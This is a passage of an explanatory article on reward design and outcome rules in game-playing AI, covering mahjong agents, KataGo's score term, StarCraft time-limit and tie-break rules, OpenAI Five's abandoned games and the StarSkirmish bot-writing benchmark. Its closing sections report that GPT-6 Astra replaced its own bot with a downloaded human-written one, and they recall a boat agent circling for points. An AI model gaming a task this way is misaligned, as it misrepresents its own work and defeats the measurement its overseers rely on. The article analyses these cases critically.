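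The agents also played differently. In one example, the agent has a big lead and a good hand in the last round. The version trained on round scores discards a risky tile to try to win the round. Both versions trained with the predictor discard a tile that another player has just thrown away safely, and the agent keeps first place.

Suphx leaves one decision to a handwritten rule, which stops it from declaring a winning hand in the last round if it would still finish the game in last place. Mortal has a similar rule.

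Suphx played 5,760 games in Tenhou's expert room and ranked above 99.99% of the site's rated players.

| Player | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 8.74 |
| Humans who had reached 10 dan | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% | 7.46 |
| NAGA (2019 version) | 25.6% | 27.2% | 25.9% | 21.1% | 6.64 |

About two thirds of Suphx's lead over the top humans came from finishing last less often. If it had matched the humans' rates of first and second place but kept its own rate of last place, its stable rank would have been about 8.35. Tenhou's points encourage avoiding last place, whereas a winner-takes-all reward would count only first places, where Suphx's lead was just 1.3 percentage points.

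The predictor was trained on human games, so it forecasts how people would finish from a given position, not how copies of Suphx would. It also does not account for how lucky a player's starting tiles were. Li and colleagues suggest that winning with an easy hand should earn less than winning with a difficult one. *深層強化学習を用いた麻雀プレイヤの構築* (2020) (building a mahjong player using deep reinforcement learning) reports that rewards from such a predictor did not improve the agent's average position in *Suzume-jan*, a simplified form of mahjong.

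### Mahjong agents since Suphx

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ as two more programs that have reached 10 dan on Tenhou. Tencent announced a stable rank of 10.68 for LuckyJ, according to TechNode's *Tencent's mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023). LuckyJ needed 1,321 games to reach 10 dan, while Suphx needed 5,373. But a stable rank usually takes a few thousand games to become reliable, so the size of LuckyJ's lead is uncertain.

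Most strong mahjong agents have started by learning from human games. In *Mahjax*, Nishimori, Okano and colleagues (2026) call learning mahjong from scratch promising but underexplored, and they built a simulator fast enough to attempt it, running up to two million steps a second on eight graphics cards. Their first agent still started by imitating a rule-based program. After further training, it played against three copies of the imitation agent, and its average finishing position was better than the 2.5 expected among equal players. These games lasted a single round, so the agent never had to protect a lead between rounds. Nishimori and colleagues note that full games also require players to defend a position and cooperate temporarily with rivals.

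### Points that don't matter in Go

In Go, two players surround territory on a board, and the one with more points at the end wins. Players always know the margin, but in most competitions a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

An agent trained only to win will give up points when it is ahead if doing so makes a win more likely. Suppose it leads by 20 points and can choose between two moves. One keeps the whole lead but allows a complicated fight, and wins 97% of the time. The other gives up 10 points to end the fight, and wins 99% of the time. The outcome reward favours the second move, which is correct for an agent that only needs to win. A mahjong player in the lead throws away a good hand for the same reason.

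When an agent leads by so much that every reasonable move wins, it has no reason to keep its points. Its choice between a good move and a wasteful one then depends on tiny errors in its forecasts. A losing agent has the same problem, because all its moves look equally hopeless.

Agents rewarded only for winning are less useful to people who want to study their own games. A player who asks about a move in a position that is already won would like to know that it lost eight points, but the agent's estimated chance of winning barely changes. These agents also have trouble in handicap games, where the weaker player gets free moves at the start. The stronger side begins far behind, and an agent that rates its position as hopeless has little to guide its choice of moves.

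KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play, addresses this with a second term, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives analysis and handicap games as the reasons. If x is the final margin in points, KataGo's search looks for the moves with the highest average value of

sign(x) + c · f((x − x₀) / b), where f(z) = (2/π) arctan(z)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, b is the width of the board, usually 19, and x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search. The number c, which sets how much points matter, was 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

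The function f rises steeply near zero and flattens towards −1 and +1, so with c = 0.4 the score cannot add or subtract more than 0.4. A guaranteed win is worth at least 0.6 and a guaranteed loss at most −0.6, whatever the margins. The fighting-game reward with λ = 3 had no such limit.

The score can still change a decision when the result is uncertain. The next table applies the formula to the two moves above, assuming that KataGo predicts a 20-point win and that a loss would be by 10 points.

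| Move | Win or loss | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead and fight (97%) | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| Give up 10 points and settle (99%) | 0.98 | −0.12 | 0.86 |

KataGo would choose to fight, losing two more games in every hundred to keep the ten points. Near the expected margin, one extra point is worth about two thirds of a percentage point of win probability. The score term can therefore lead to more losses, and a designer who cared only about wins would make c smaller or leave the term out.

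The limit on the score term also discourages risky attempts to gain many points. Suppose KataGo is sure to win and can risk 5 points for a 10% chance of gaining 50. The gamble gains half a point on average, so it would increase the expected reward if reward were proportional to the margin. Under KataGo's formula, the gamble is worth −0.03, because 50 extra points are worth less than five times as much as 5.

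Moving x₀ to the expected margin keeps the curve steepest around the scores the game is likely to end with. For a player who expects to win by 40, two more points then add 0.027, compared with 0.005 if x₀ stayed at zero. With x₀ fixed at zero, KataGo would play nearly as carelessly with a big lead as a program that ignored the score.

The score term affects training as well as play, because KataGo's network learns from the moves the search favors. Many Go programs resign hopeless training games to save time, but KataGo plays them to the end with a shallower search. A reward based only on winning or losing would leave little to learn from these positions, but the score term lets the network learn how a losing player can lose by less.

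## When the recorded result is not a real win

KataGo plays even hopeless training games to the end, but many competitive games stop early because time runs out or a player leaves. Someone then has to set rules for which result to record. An agent trained on that result learns to win under those rules, which may reward things the designer never thought of as winning.

### Playing for a draw

Vinyals and colleagues counted a StarCraft II game that reached 30 minutes as a tie, and the Nanjing group did the same at 15 minutes. A time limit keeps experiments from running too long, since two weak players might never finish a game. It also lets a losing player aim for a tie instead of a win.

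Suppose a player is behind and has two options. It can defend until the time limit, which it survives with probability h. Or it can attack at once, in which case it wins with probability a and otherwise loses. Let d be the reward for reaching the time limit. Defending is then worth hd − (1 − h), and attacking is worth 2a − 1. The player should attack if

a > h(1 + d) / 2

For a draw, d is 0 and the threshold is h/2, so a player with an 80% chance of surviving should attack only if its chance of winning is above 40%. If there were no time limit and defending only postponed defeat, any chance of winning would justify the attack. The SC2LE agents that lifted their buildings out of reach are an extreme case, because they were almost certain to survive and had no army to attack with.

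The stronger player has to finish the game in time, which the Nanjing group's combat network often failed to do.

The threshold also depends on how researchers count draws in evaluation. Many report only a win rate, which counts a draw the same as a loss. This makes d effectively −1 and lowers the threshold to zero, so a player who is behind should always attack. An agent trained with a reward of 0 for a draw will therefore sometimes protect a draw that is counted as a loss in evaluation.

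### Deciding the game on kills

Another way to end a long game is to name a winner. StarSkirmish is a benchmark in which language models write programs, called bots, that play StarCraft: Brood War. A bot wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. If neither has done so after 60 minutes, the bot with the higher combined score for enemy units killed and buildings razed wins. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) takes this rule from BASIL, a ladder on which StarCraft bots play one another.

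Under this rule, d is −1 for the player who is behind on kills and +1 for the player who is ahead. The table shows the effect on a player with an 80% chance of surviving to the limit and a 30% chance of winning by attacking.

| Rule at the time limit | Value of defending | Value of attacking | Chance of winning needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Kills decide, player is behind on kills | −1.0 | −0.4 | Any |
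| Kills decide, player is ahead on kills | +0.6 | −0.4 | 80% |

The tie-break removes the reward for hiding when a player is behind in every respect. An agent that floated its buildings into a corner would lose because it had killed less than its opponent. The combat network would probably have won many of the games it drew, since it had already destroyed most of the enemy's forces. But draws have one advantage for beginners, because they make surviving better than losing, whereas under the tie-break nearly all of the SC2LE agents' games would have been losses.

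The last row of the table is more troubling because a player can lead on kills and still be losing. The tie-break ignores both sides' income, bases and surviving armies. For example, one player might kill 20 workers in an early raid, but the opponent replaces them, takes over more mineral fields and has an army twice as large after 55 minutes. If there has been little fighting since the raid, the weaker player is ahead on kills and should avoid battle for the last five minutes. The rules will then record a win for that player, who might have lost everything if the game had lasted five minutes longer.

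A third option for a player who is slightly behind on kills is to improve the count without trying to defeat the opponent. If the gap is 600 points, a raid that kills units worth 1,000 and loses units worth 300 is enough to take the lead. Workers and isolated buildings are better targets than the enemy army, and the raiders should retreat as soon as their player is ahead. This is sound play under the tie-break, but it would make little sense if the game were going to continue.

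Using the in-game score to decide the winner does less harm than using it as the reward, because the size of the lead does not matter. A bot ahead by one point gets the same win as a bot ahead by 10,000, so it has no reason to keep an opponent alive to get more kills.

### Time limits that exist only in training

A designer may limit the length of training games to save computing power, even though the finished agent will play without a limit. Recording a draw when a game reaches the limit teaches the agent to stall, which is useless in real games.

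The designer can avoid this by replacing the draw with the value function's forecast at the cut-off. If the forecast is −0.8, the player who is behind gets −0.8 instead of 0 at the limit, and so gains nothing by waiting for it. But enough games must finish to keep the forecasts accurate. If nearly every game reaches the cut-off, the value function is trained mostly on its own forecasts.

If the time limit does apply in real games, the agent should treat it as an actual ending, and its inputs should include the time remaining. An outnumbered army that is about to lose has a very different value with ten seconds left than with ten minutes left, and a network without that input has to give both situations the same estimate.

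### Opponents who leave

After the matches against OG, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report that it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, but the human team had abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins.

According to the researchers, people often left games they were losing against OpenAI Five. Some left straight after the draft, in which the two teams take turns choosing heroes, because they thought the other team had the better heroes. Since OpenAI Five never left a game, the researchers counted every abandoned game as a win for it. They acknowledge that a small number of players probably left for technical or personal reasons.

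Counting a departure as a defeat is normal in online games, where people routinely concede without waiting for their last building to fall. How much the choice matters here is easy to calculate:

| Treatment of the 3,140 abandoned games | OpenAI Five's win rate |
|---|---|
| Count as wins | 99.4% |
| Leave out | 99.0% |
| Count as losses | 56.2% |

The last figure is a lower limit, since it assumes that the humans would have won every game they abandoned. They would have had to win about 22% of those games to bring OpenAI Five's win rate below 90%. That is hard to believe, because they won only 1% of the games they finished, and people are more likely to leave when they are behind. The conclusion that OpenAI Five was much stronger than its public opponents doesn't depend on the abandoned games.

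Those games are poor evidence on narrower questions. They don't show that OpenAI Five could destroy the enemy ancient once it had a lead, and the ones that ended after the draft contain no fighting. Measuring how well the agent finishes games, or how long it takes to win, requires the 4,075 wins that were played out, but that sample is biased because it leaves out many of the most one-sided games.

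OpenAI Five did not learn from these public games, so the researchers' decision to count departures as wins could not affect its behaviour. If it had trained against people who were free to leave, with departures counted the same way, anything that made them quit would have earned it a win, including play so tedious that nobody wanted to continue.

### StarSkirmish

StarSkirmish measures how strong a bot a language model can write in one hour. The bot and its opponents all play Protoss. Each model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two standard code libraries. It can compile its program, play practice games and read records of them. When the hour ends, the system takes whatever is in the bot folder. The bot's own rules then control every unit, without further input from the model.

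An earlier benchmark, LLM Skirmish (2026), also had language models write code for one-on-one strategy games, but let them change their strategies between rounds of a five-round tournament.

The first version of StarSkirmish, published on September 26, 2026, tested ten models with five bots each. These 50 bots played one another, the three demonstration bots and nine bots written by people, with six games per pairing. McPheeters converted the results into Elo ratings and then into expected win rates, on a scale where the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust, the strongest bot written by people, scored 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place among the models.

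The second version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), replaced the ratings with plain win rates. The models' bots no longer play one another. Each plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten written by people and the three demonstration bots, for a total of 234 games. Because the opponents are fixed, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' results, which makes scores easier to compare over time.

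GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with win rates between 37% and 39%. Against the three best human-written bots (Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain), Astra's bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 out of 270). A bot can therefore have a respectable overall win rate even if it almost always loses to strong opponents. McPheeters adds that real bot tournaments are much harder than his three two-player maps.

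The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, and scored 37 after practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. Since the practice opponents are the same 13 bots that later determine the score, practice may partly teach a model to beat these particular programs. That would raise its score even if its bot were no better against other opponents, just as agents raised their win rate against the built-in opponent by learning its patterns of play.

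### The match of October 2

In a StarSkirmish match on October 2, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played each other and Pluto, the self-play bot for Brood War. Astra struggled all day. According to Kotzer (2026), in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*, Astra then downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and replaced its own bot with it.

McPheeters posted that he was letting Astra continue after rolling back its code "so its not contaminated". *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes the swap as an attempt and notes that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one.

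That agrees with the objective McPheeters had published six days earlier, for each model to write a Protoss bot. In the September benchmark, he also told the models to keep going until the hour was up. Neither his post about the match nor the press reports quote Astra's instructions for that day, so it is unclear whether Astra was explicitly forbidden to download another bot. If it was, it broke a rule. If it was told only to produce a winning bot and had internet access, it used a gap in its instructions that most people would have recognised as one.

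After a series of losses, Astra downloaded the best bot available and used it in place of a weak one. Several accounts say that Astra got frustrated and cheated, but the order of events doesn't reveal a motive. The swap was an effective way to win more games, whether or not anything like frustration was involved.

How well Astra did on its own afterwards is also unclear. Kotzer reports that a few hours later McPheeters called it capable of clearing top-tier bots. By Sunday, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), he was asking whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and two hours later he answered that it could not. The posts Slashdot quotes don't name the opponent. The 7% in the benchmark two weeks later is closer to these posts than to McPheeters's earlier claim, although the bots in that benchmark came from separate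 one-hour runs.

### Circling boats and copied bots

The CoastRunners boat, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, failed in a different way. OpenAI's researchers had assumed in 2016 that a boat that scored well would also finish, but the game awards points for hitting targets, not for progress around the course.

A reward for finishing position would have fixed that problem, because a boat that never crosses the finish line would earn nothing, however many targets it hit. An outcome reward likewise removes the failures in which an agent scores well without winning.

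It would not have helped with Astra, because Stardust really does destroy its opponents' buildings, and the games it won would have been genuine wins under the rules of StarCraft. But those wins would not have shown how well Astra can write a bot, which is what StarSkirmish is meant to measure. A win rate doesn't record who wrote the winning program, so a perfect copy of Stardust would have scored 100 by definition on the September scale, the highest score of any model. Finishing position in a boat race has a similar limitation, because it doesn't record whether a boat rammed its rivals.

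The two behaviours also arose differently. The boat learned to circle because training made the actions that earned points more likely, whereas Astra was pursuing a goal someone had assigned it and was not being trained during the match. OpenAI may have encouraged such shortcuts by the way it rewarded earlier versions of the model for completing tasks, but a single match is not enough evidence to tell.

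By the second version of the benchmark, McPheeters had turned off the models' tools for searching and reading the web, and they had no other internet access, so a model can no longer download Stardust during its hour. The measure is still the win rate. A model may still reuse code from the demonstration bots and the two libraries, which McPheeters supplies for that purpose. The organiser has to check separately where borrowed code came from, because its source determines whether it is acceptable and the win rate doesn't show it.
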